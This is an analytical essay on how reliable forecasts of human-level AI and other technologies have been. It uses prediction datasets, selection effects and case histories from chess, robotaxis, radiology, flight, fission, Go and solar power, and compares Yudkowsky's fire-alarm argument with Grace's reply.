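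However, the table is weak evidence for any particular difference between groups. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 forecasts. If those are the true sizes, the 13 percent for "others" is one forecast, and a gap as large as the one between AGI researchers and other AI researchers would arise by chance about one time in six. Even a real difference would not show that the experts were more accurate, because it could equally mean that optimists are more likely to go into AI.

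### Do the new forecasts look like the failed ones?

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains another flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. A forecast can fail only after its date has passed, so the failures known at any time overrepresent short-range forecasts.

Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person says AI is ten years away, another says twenty and a third says thirty. By 2012, six of these nine forecasts have failed: all three ten-year forecasts, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Half of the failures are ten-year forecasts, compared with a third of all the forecasts, even though people made the same predictions every time. So if forecasting habits had stayed the same, the failed forecasts should have been shorter on average than the rest. A close match between the two groups suggests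 that habits had changed, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred from it.

It is better to compare old forecasts with new ones directly, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection that excludes duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and adds a few missing predictions. This left 65 of the original 95. Forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. The share of forecasters expecting AI within any given number of years never differed between the two groups by more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

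Only the forecasts made before 1980 stand out. All six predicted a shorter wait for human-level AI than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance about one time in 64. But six public statements are a small sample of the field's views, and the researchers who answered a 1972 survey were considerably more cautious.

If people in 1995 and 2010 predicted that human-level AI was the same number of years away, perhaps they learned little from the years between. But the collection can't be fully scored yet. Its median predicted date is 2030 by Armstrong's method, so at least half of the predicted dates have not arrived.

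### What a third in one band can show

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala called this cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer to put AI about twenty years away. About half the forecasts in the cleaned collection put AI within thirty years. If half of the 95 were spread evenly over those thirty years, about 16 would fall in a ten-year band. The actual number seems to be about twice that.

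Part of the excess may come from converting predictions to single years. If Armstrong treated "within forty years" as a range, that prediction would be recorded as exactly twenty years. AI Impacts objects that this method can imply a fifty-year disagreement between someone who says AI will come "in about 100 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years", though they probably do not disagree by that much.

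The forecasts are also far from independent. Muehlhauser found that 23 of the 65 in the cleaned collection came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and another 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who had been in contact since the 1990s. If members of such a group persuade each other of a date, counting their forecasts separately means counting the same opinion many times.

Most importantly, forecasts made around the same time can cluster at a similar distance simply because they name similar dates. Most of these predictions were made within twenty years of each other. Any forecast of 2030 made between 2005 and 2012 was 18 to 25 years out and fell into the band, whether or not the forecaster favored twenty years. Showing that people prefer a particular distance would require many forecasts from well-separated decades, but this collection has only six from before 1980, followed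 by a long gap.

Forecasters have put human-level AI about twenty years away more often than any other distance, though about two-thirds of them gave a different figure. This supports a modest version of the joke. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) similarly finds weak evidence that forecasters favor dates around twenty years away, and little evidence that a bias causes this.

### Who publishes a date

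Published forecasts can make AI look closer than most people in the field believe it is, even if every forecaster is honest and consistent. Suppose a hundred researchers expect human-level AI on dates spread evenly over the next century. Half of those who expect it within thirty years publish their date, but only a tenth of the others do. The published record then contains 15 forecasts of thirty years or less and 7 longer ones, so about two-thirds of the forecasts are for thirty years or less, while 70 percent of the researchers expect a longer wait. Ten years later, the dates of another ten researchers fall within thirty years and half of them publish, so forecasts of thirty years or less can keep appearing without anyone changing their mind.

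There are good reasons to expect the collection to contain too many early dates. AI Impacts (2015) argues that people who think AI is close are more worried or excited about it, which gives them more reason to make predictions, and that publishers prefer surprising claims to dull ones. The preference for surprise could also favour very late dates, but worry and excitement favour only early ones. MIRI, which commissioned the original search, has also said that the collection probably includes too many people who thought AI was imminent.

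The way researchers collect forecasts can add to the problem. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, by being taken for a human in conversation, before the end of 2029. The original collection recorded Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no". It also contained several seventy-year forecasts from people who had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". It recorded the first answer as a seventy-year forecast and left out the other two. A survey that offered "within 40 years" would have produced forty-year forecasts from the same people.

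A collection of predictions can miss late forecasts even if the collector makes no mistake. AI Impacts imagines ten authors writing books about life in 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it, so a later search of the books will find only early forecasts.

To estimate the size of these effects, AI Impacts compared predictions that people volunteered in public with surveys of similar people. About half of the seven surveys gave later dates than the matching public predictions, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. AI Impacts therefore estimates that the effects shift the median by less than a decade, but warns that it matched the groups only roughly.

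Surveys can still have a selection bias, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this effect is larger, on the scale of decades, and strongest among AGI researchers. In the cleaned collection, the median date given after 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. But this 18-year gap could also arise if AGI researchers knew more about their subject, so it is not a measure of bias alone.

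These effects justify moving the median of a set of published forecasts later by some years, but not applying the same correction to a particular person's forecast without looking at the reasons for it. Someone who publishes a date because they expect AI soon may have good grounds to.

### AI just before the forecaster dies

Another explanation for short forecasts is that people hope AI will save them from death. The *Maes-Garreau law* is the conjecture that forecasters date a hoped-for technology to just before the end of their own lives. It comes from a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. She did not keep her data, but according to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she plotted the dates when people expected to copy their minds into computers against the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched for every person.

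Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned the idea into a law in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He charted predictions of the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI makes the future unimaginable, and found that half of the forecasters expected it before they died. This is weak support, since he assumed they would all live to be 100. The chart also tests a looser claim than Maes's, which was that the predicted dates came just in time. Kelly's wording requires only that the technology arrive within the forecaster's lifetime, so a thirty-year-old who says "in ten years" fits it.

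Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter version of the law on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 (22 percent) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. The share should have been much higher if the law described most forecasters.

Another test is whether older forecasters predict a shorter wait for AI. If people expect AI just before they die, they might predict a wait of fifty years at age thirty and ten years at seventy. AI Impacts found almost no relationship between age and predicted wait in the cleaned collection. The correlation was −0.017, where −1 would match that pattern perfectly. A few extremely late forecasts can hide a relationship in a sample this small, but the two tests together make a strong effect unlikely.

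The law may still be true of the people Maes studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that copying a mind into a computer might directly save someone from death, while human-level AI by itself would not. Wishful thinking about survival should therefore affect forecasts of mind copying much more. But Maes's data is lost, so nobody has shown that it does.

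## Technologies that arrived later than forecast

Counting fusion and AI forecasts shows how far the dates moved, but case histories are better for finding out why. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) argues that people confuse processes that take very different lengths of time. A new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer, while hype can build within a year. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption takes twenty years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping an economy takes more than fifty. Someone who sees a demonstration and expects the product to spread as fast as the hype will therefore forecast its adoption decades too early.

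These figures are rules of thumb, and Brooks illustrates them with examples he chose himself. Chatbots are an obvious exception, since hundreds of millions of people were using them within three years of ChatGPT's release. But separating the stages helps show where the delay occurred for three well-known forecasts, about chess, driverless cars and radiology.

### Chess

In a 1957 talk on machines that think, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon had written the talk with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They also predicted that within the same ten years computers would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would take seriously, and that most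 theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) include Simon's reasons for his forecast. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Other programs designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, composed music and played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play chess at a basic level. Simon thought these programs worked much as people do, using *heuristics*, rules of thumb for picking out promising options without examining them all. He reasoned that if researchers now understood how people solved hard problems, computers should soon solve them too. But he warned that successful examples were "still very few".

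The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within a year. In their reply, *Letter to the Editor*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized his view that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". In 1968, just after the deadline passed, the chess master David Levy bet that no program would beat him in the next ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in playing a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. He won the bet in 1978. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, forty years after Simon's ten-year forecast.

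One explanation is that Simon was wrong about the method. IBM's *Deep Blue* attributes the victory to brute force, since the machine could evaluate 200 million positions per second. No computer in 1967 could have come close to that speed. On this account, computers became champions through the exhaustive search that heuristics were supposed to make unnecessary.

Simon disagreed, at least in print. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata compared the winning machine with the version that had lost to Kasparov a year earlier. The new one was twice as fast, but looking one turn further ahead multiplied the number of positions by four or five, so doubling the speed gained at most half a turn. Grandmasters saw a much larger improvement, which Simon and Munakata credited to better knowledge of chess. Their arithmetic is right,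 but it covers only the last year of progress in a machine that was already enormously fast. It doesn't show that a slow machine with the same knowledge could have won. Simon seems to have felt this difficulty himself. In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon*, Gobet (2001) recalls that Simon was pleased by the result but disappointed that brute force had achieved it.

Simon did not regard his chess forecast as a failure. When William Rapaport, a computer scientist, asked him for a reference to it, Simon replied that his four predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). According to Gobet, Simon considered thirty years instead of ten a small error, but the wait was forty years. A new forecast could be corrected by this example either by multiplying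 it by four or by adding thirty years. A forecast of twenty years would become eighty by the first method and fifty by the second, and a single case cannot show which is better.

Simon's generation made a larger mistake about what a computer chess champion would mean. According to a history quoted by Coefficient Giving, the early AI researchers believed that the essence of great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought. When a machine won, Simon and Munakata acknowledged that computers were "still far behind people in performing in complex everyday environments". Someone who correctly predicted the chess victory in 1997 but expected human-level AI to follow shortly would still have been wrong about AI.

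### Driverless cars

In 1987, a van drove itself for 20 kilometres along a public freeway near Munich at 90 kilometres per hour, according to Brooks (2018). Carmakers began to promise self-driving cars almost thirty years later.

In December 2015 Elon Musk told *Fortune* that Tesla would have complete autonomy in about two years. He reasoned that the company already had all the pieces and only had to refine them and make them work in a huge number of environments. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. If complete autonomy and the robotaxis count as the same goal, his date moved about three years in a little over three years, a slip of roughly one year per year. None of Musk's forecasts came true on time, and neither did Ford's 2016 announcement that it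 would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021.

Brooks has tracked twenty such predictions by executives, which he collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and by his count none had come true by January 2026, even late. His standard is strict, since he does not call a car self-driving if it can get help from a remote human. A more lenient judge might have found some partial successes. In 2020, for example, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a taxi service to the public near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

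Self-driving cars were also easy to write off too early. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was the first company to run a regular robotaxi service in the centre of a major city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian who had just been hit by another vehicle, and General Motors suspended the service. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described sceptics as "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets.

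Less than three years later, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). A service that carries so many passengers is no longer a demonstration. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, though the company has an obvious interest in that result.

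The remaining difficulties mostly involve unusual situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and so many requests came at once that stopped cars blocked intersections. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars were still running on city streets a week later.

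Thirty-nine years after the Munich drive, the leading robotaxi company had stopped taking passengers on freeways. Some invented numbers show how a demonstration can succeed long before a service is reliable. Suppose a car meets something it cannot handle once every thousand miles. A twelve-mile demonstration, about the length of the Munich drive, would go perfectly about 99 times in 100, but a fleet that drives a million miles a week would get stuck a thousand times a week. To reduce that to once a week, engineers would have to make failures a thousand times rarer, and the demonstration would look almost the same. Most of the work was therefore in meeting Musk's condition that the pieces must work in a huge number of environments.

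Waymo's cars still rely on human help. Remote staff give a car instructions when it can't handle a situation, and gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs like closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks expects the business's profitability to depend on how often people have to intervene. A taxi company replaces its drivers to save on wages, so a car that drives well but needs frequent help may not be worth buying, even if it is a technical success.

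### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He had good grounds for this forecast, because his group's network had beaten older methods of recognising objects in photographs in 2012, and a scan is also an image. Hospitals also had huge numbers of scans to train a network on.

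At first, progress seemed to be ahead of the forecast. In 2017, Stanford researchers tested a network called CheXNet on 420 chest X-rays, and it detected pneumonia better than the average of four radiologists. But Zech and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained for the same task often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that were not in their training data. The networks could identify which hospital an image came from, which helps predict pneumonia if one training hospital has more of it than another, but doesn't help at a new hospital.

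Later systems have helped with real patients. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that breast screening with AI support detected 29 percent more cancers than ordinary screening and required 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The software highlighted suspicious areas and selected which mammograms needed a second reader.

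Radiology jobs did not disappear as AI entered the field. Mousa (2025), in *The algorithm will see you now*, reports that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, yet residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015.

Mousa gives several reasons why AI has not replaced radiologists. Most AI tools look for one problem on one kind of scan, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Regulators and insurers treat a program that assists a doctor very differently from one that acts alone. Radiologists also spend only a minority of their time interpreting images, and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and other doctors. And when scans can be read faster, doctors tend to order more of them, so faster reading does not have to mean fewer radiologists.

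Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a reasonable defence of his forecast, since programs did match specialists on some narrow tasks within five years, but it is a poor defence of his advice to stop training radiologists. An American who began specialist training in 2017 would have finished in the early 2020s and found employers short of radiologists. The advice depended on Hinton being right about the law, the consequences of mistakes and the number of scans, as well as about the software. Mousa's figures end in 2025, however, so they cannot show how better software will affect the profession later.

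### Where the delays came from

In all three cases, forecasters saw a demonstration and thought most of the work was done. Simon had a program that proved theorems, carmakers had prototypes that drove well on ordinary roads, and Hinton had networks that recognised objects in photographs. For cars and scans, much of the remaining work was handling rare or unfamiliar situations, which a short demonstration almost never includes.

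Regulation and demand delayed driverless cars and AI radiology even where the machines worked, but they cannot explain the delay in chess, because a chess computer needs no licence, insurance or customers to win a match. Simon's forecast was off by thirty years entirely because he misjudged how long the research would take. His was the largest miss of the three, even though deployment mattered least in chess.

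IPv6, the new version of the internet's addressing system, faced no technical obstacle but was adopted slowly, almost entirely because people found ways to keep using the old version. Engineers had defined IPv6 by 1996 because the old version was running out of addresses. According to Brooks, the target date for switching over was still two years away in 2010, and at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2 and 20 percent of traffic, depending on the kind of traffic. Brooks admits that his own methods would have predicted universal adoption by about 2010. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he also cites his own research, which contributed to a technique that took thirty years to start becoming practical and is now basic to drones and mobile robots.

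This distinction matters for AI timelines because some forecast what AI will be able to do and others forecast what it will have replaced. Slow regulators and cautious customers are reasons to expect AI to take longer to do most people's jobs, but they would delay AI's ability to do those jobs only if slow sales also reduced research funding.

Chess, driverless cars and radiology are famous misses, so they cannot show how late the average forecast is. Levy's bet about computer chess was correct, but far fewer people quote it than Simon's failed forecast. The cases also give little support to the idea that a late technology never arrives, since chess computers now beat every human player and robotaxis carry paying passengers.

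### How Brooks's own predictions have done

Brooks's list of predictions avoids some of this selection because he published it in advance and cannot quietly drop the failures. It appeared on 1 January 2018 and covers self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He promised to score the predictions every year until 2050. Some have a "by" date, but most have only a "no earlier than" date.

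| Prediction made in 2018 | Date given | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | Not before 2032 | Waymo had a similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026 |
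| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context on the market | 2025 | Not achieved, in Brooks's view |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Not achieved; one company paused its flights for two years |

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought him a pessimist. His electric-car prediction supports this conclusion. Enthusiasts attacked it as gloomy in 2018, but sales were less than a third of the level he had said they would reach no earlier than 2027.

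But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the technology comes early. If electric cars reached 30 percent of sales in 2090, this prediction would still count as correct. A forecaster who said "not before 2028" about every technology would be right about all the slow ones without predicting when any of them would arrive. Brooks's score is therefore good evidence that many promises were too early, but weak evidence that he can predict when technologies will arrive.

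Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis in San Francisco is the most instructive miss. He wrote in January 2025 that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, eight years ahead of his date. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because remote workers help the cars and the drop-off points are less flexible than a human driver's. Both objections are fair. In July 2026, though, he agreed to count cars with remote help when scoring his prediction about fifty cities, where the looser definition could not hurt his score. If he also counted them in San Francisco, the drop-off points would be his only remaining reason not to concede that he had clearly expected too little.

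Definitions can also lower his score. He marked himself too optimistic on conversational agents because language models lack a lasting memory of their own. Companies were already selling chatbots that stored notes about earlier conversations, so another judge might have counted that forecast as correct.

Brooks also says he predicted that something big would appear and that someone would already have published the key paper, but he did not foresee language models. In the same 2018 post he wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate systems for separate tasks. A single language model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, so this looks like his worst forecast about AI. It has never appeared on the scorecard because he gave it no date.

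## Technologies that arrived sooner than forecast

Brooks's remark about point solutions was wrong because AI could do more than he expected. Forecasters have made the same kind of mistake about powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction, the game of Go and solar power. People who expect AI soon cite these cases, much as doubters cite Herbert Simon's chess forecast. Flight, the chain reaction and Go each depended on a breakthrough that most people did not expect. Solar power grew quickly for decades, while official forecasters kept expecting the growth to slow.

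### Flight

The best-known example in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is that Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* traces the number to a self-deprecating story Wilbur told while accepting a medal in Paris on 5 November 1908. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another of his recollections, that he had predicted people would fly, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so "fifty years" and "not within our lifetime" may express the same opinion, but a thousand years is a different prediction. The three versions agree only that he was discouraged and thought success was a long way off.

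The brothers' letters from the time, collected in Smithsonian Education's *Research and Experiment*, and a chronology by NASA (2023) show how their expectations changed.

| Date | What the Wrights had done | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| September 1900 | Nearly finished their first glider | Perhaps never to solve the problem |
| August 1901 | Glided almost 400 feet, with far less lift than they had calculated | Fifty years or more (recollection) |
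| October 1901 | Begun testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel | More accurate tables of air pressure than anyone had published |
| December 1902 | Made 700 to 1,000 controlled glides, the longest 622 feet | To build a machine with an engine |
| June 1903 | Built the engine and propellers | That the propellers would work, subject to testing |
| 17 December 1903 | Flown four times under power, the longest flight 852 feet | – |

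Wilbur's despair therefore lasted about two months. He had made a better forecast in September 1900, when he wrote to his father that once a machine was under proper control, "the motor problem will be quickly solved". The brothers gained that control in October 1902, when they linked a movable rudder to the mechanism that twisted the wings. By that December they were building the engine, and they flew under power a year later, 28 months after flight had looked remote to them.

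The other famous forecast was printed at the time, in a *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903. Two days earlier, a flying machine built by Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had fallen into the Potomac. The editorial suggested that a working one might take between one million and ten million years. The editors meant the number as a joke, but they seriously thought the effort "might be employed more profitably". According to NASA, the Wrights began assembling their powered machine the day the editorial appeared. They flew 69 days later (Commonplace Facts, 2022).

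The editors could have known more about the Wrights' work. An engineering journal had printed Wilbur's lecture on the gliders in December 1901, *Scientific American* had described the experiments two months later, and a French magazine had published scale drawings of the 1902 glider in August 1903. The editors judged the field by its most famous project, which was not its best one. Such misjudgements continued even after the Wrights succeeded. In January 1905 a US Army board turned them down because their machine "has not yet been brought to the stage of practical operation", although Wilbur had already flown it for five minutes, almost four times around a field.

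In the Paris speech, Wilbur also claimed that his mistake had cured him of making predictions, but *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter dated 1 January 1908, contradicts this. In it, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He noted with some satisfaction that two years earlier three of his rivals in France had predicted, much too optimistically, that someone there would surpass the Wrights within three months. Twelve days later, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. Wilbur could have replied that the French had learned from published accounts of his gliders, so their solution was not independent. Even so, the person who knew most about flying had again expected progress to take longer than it did.

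### The nuclear chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *The Times* reported the remark the next day. Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at nuclei. Nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Yudkowsky describes the remark as a dismissal of energy from atomic fission, but nobody knew of fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was right about proton bombardment but wrong to extend his conclusion to every other method.

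The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in London and was annoyed by it. By his later account, he was waiting at a traffic light when he thought of a way around the difficulty. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would release four, and so on. After eighty doublings, one neutron would become about 10²⁴, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium. The traffic light story rests on his recollection, but his 1934 patent applications document the idea.

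Szilard's experiments failed to find an element that would work. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, and suggested withdrawing it. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin submitted the chemical evidence that neutrons split uranium. A few weeks later Szilard asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter. The letter is a better example than Wilbur's remark of a builder failing to see how close his technology was, because Szilard wrote it at the time and had thought about the problem for five years.

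Yudkowsky's example is Enrico Fermi, who, he writes, was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The figure comes from Szilard's reminiscences. Szilard recalled that Fermi called the prospect a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, answered 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi's estimate was less of a mistake than it sounds, because things with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. He did not hold to it for long. By March 1939, experiments at Columbia University, including his own, had shown that each fission released about two neutrons. On 2 December 1942 he ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite under the stands of a Chicago sports field.

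Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said in 1940 that net power from fission was fifty years off, but he admits he did not keep the citation, so the claim adds nothing to the case.

### Go

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. To beat a professional, programs needed nine extra stones in 2008, four in 2012, and still about four in early 2014. That spring, *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs, when a machine would win without any. "I think maybe ten years", he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. His answer is better evidence than Dave Churchill's guess about what experts would have said just before AlphaGo, because a reporter wrote it down in advance.

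AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, less than two years after Coulom had forecast that such a win was ten years away.

His guess was reasonable given the programs he knew. They chose moves mainly by playing out huge numbers of partly random games and counting the wins, and their progress against professionals had stalled. AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks that picked out promising moves and estimated who was ahead. A careful reader could have anticipated this about a year earlier, though not with certainty. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and colleagues, December 2014) showed that a network could predict 55 percent of expert players' moves and, without any search,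 beat an older program almost every time.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional Go player, in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the match secret until January 2016. Any forecast made during those three months that computers were years from beating a professional at Go was already wrong.

It is less clear how much Go revealed about human-level AI. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as a sign that fairly general methods would go further than he had thought, whereas Deep Blue had mostly shown that chess was easier than people believed. He wrote that people had once named Go as something they would see shortly before the end. One reader asked who had said this, since he had heard only that Go would take another ten years. Another replied that Go had been on his own list, and that AI's success at it had made him far more worried.

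### Solar power

In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the International Energy Agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, fourteen years early, and had about 1,419 gigawatts by the end of 2023.

The agency's path implied growth of about 12 percent a year, but actual growth from 2009 to 2023 averaged 34 percent. In the preceding decade it had been around 40 percent. A forecaster who extended that rate would have predicted about 2,600 gigawatts for 2023, nearly twice the actual figure. The agency's path gives about 110 gigawatts, a thirteenth of the actual figure. Even Greenpeace's forecast of 921 gigawatts by 2030 was too low.

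Expecting growth to slow also meant expecting panels to stay expensive, because manufacturers learn to make them for less as they produce more. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total ever produced has doubled, and lower prices increase sales, which leads to further doublings. Way, Ives, Mealy and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, checked 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and none was above 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, that reduced the cost by about four-fifths, compared with about a quarter under the average projection.

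The agency's outlooks repeatedly showed yearly solar installations levelling off, although each new year's figures showed them rising. Its defenders can say that the outlooks are scenarios based on governments' policies, not forecasts, and that governments later did more for solar than they had promised. This explains part of one miss, but not why later outlooks repeated the error.

Solar differs from the other cases because forecasters kept repeating this error. Nobody in 1937 could have graphed progress toward a chain reaction, because there was nothing to measure until someone found the right element. Solar forecasters could compare last year's outlook with this year's installations and correct the next one, but for years they corrected it by too little. Giving past growth more weight would address their mistake. But extrapolation has its own risks, as the overshoot to 2,600 gigawatts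 shows, and it doesn't help when a technology depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky concluded from flight and fission that a technology can look decades away to the people building it until shortly before it works. The title of his essay refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students on their own reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, but in five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky argues that people fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no event before human-level AI to make it socially acceptable to act on concerns about AI, so he thinks people who wait for one will act too late.

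His argument about forecasting does not depend on the psychology. People who say that a technology is fifty years away usually mean that they cannot see how to build it, and they may feel this way even when it is two years away. Progress depends on whoever knows most, so everyone else will notice even later. Researchers also tend to judge the remaining work by how hard it would be with today's tools, although the tools keep improving. To know that human-level AI is decades away, they would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each one is to find.

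Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that programs would not reach 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. Yudkowsky used the silence as evidence that the researchers' confidence about longer periods was not based on a model. This is a fair criticism of anyone who is certain about the next thirty years. But the answer about Winograd schemas seems to have been narrowly correct, so at least one researcher on the panel knew something about the near future. Programs passed 80 percent in mid-2019, a few months after the two years had ended.

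### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with the idea that people need a fire alarm or are waiting for one. She argues that real fire alarms do not work as he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a ringing alarm, people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. She thinks alarms mostly help by waking people, by giving them evidence that does not depend on their own judgement, or because someone in authority will insist that they leave.

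Grace argues that people usually respond to danger through a gradual exchange. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone else goes to look, and concern grows or fades depending on what they find. Scientists came to worry about the ozone layer and genetic engineering this way, without a single event that settled the matter. Embarrassment slows the process but does not stop it. Grace also doubts that the experiment proves that groups are too calm, since there was no fire and the groups were right.

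Her practical advice differs from Yudkowsky's. She advises people who learn that there will be no alarm to read the evidence as it comes in, allowing for the pressure to appear unworried, rather than assume they will never recognize the signs. If alarms are important, people can build them by choosing measurable milestones in advance and agreeing on what to do when AI reaches them.

The case histories support Grace's view that evidence builds up gradually. The Wrights' glides got longer, and their 1902 results were in print before the powered flight. The paper on Go networks came out ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. But the histories also support Yudkowsky's view that many people don't see the evidence. The *Times* editors missed what was in print, and nobody outside DeepMind could have read about a secret match. American physicists withheld their results on fission from 1940, so the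 public record was more than two years behind by the time Fermi's pile ran.

### What a feeling of distance is worth

How much Yudkowsky's argument should change a forecast depends on how often technologies that are close feel far away. Suppose that, before any experts are asked, a technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that experts say "decades" about 95 percent of technologies that are further off, and that they say it about this one.

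Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving soon, and experts say it is decades away. If they would say so just as often about a technology that was about to arrive, the chance stays at 10 percent. If they would say it half the time, the chance falls to 5.5 percent, and if only one time in ten, to about 1 percent. The chance doesn't rise in any of these cases. The argument can therefore show that experts' doubts are a poor reason to rule out early arrival, but not that early arrival is likely. Yudkowsky accepts this much, writing that people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

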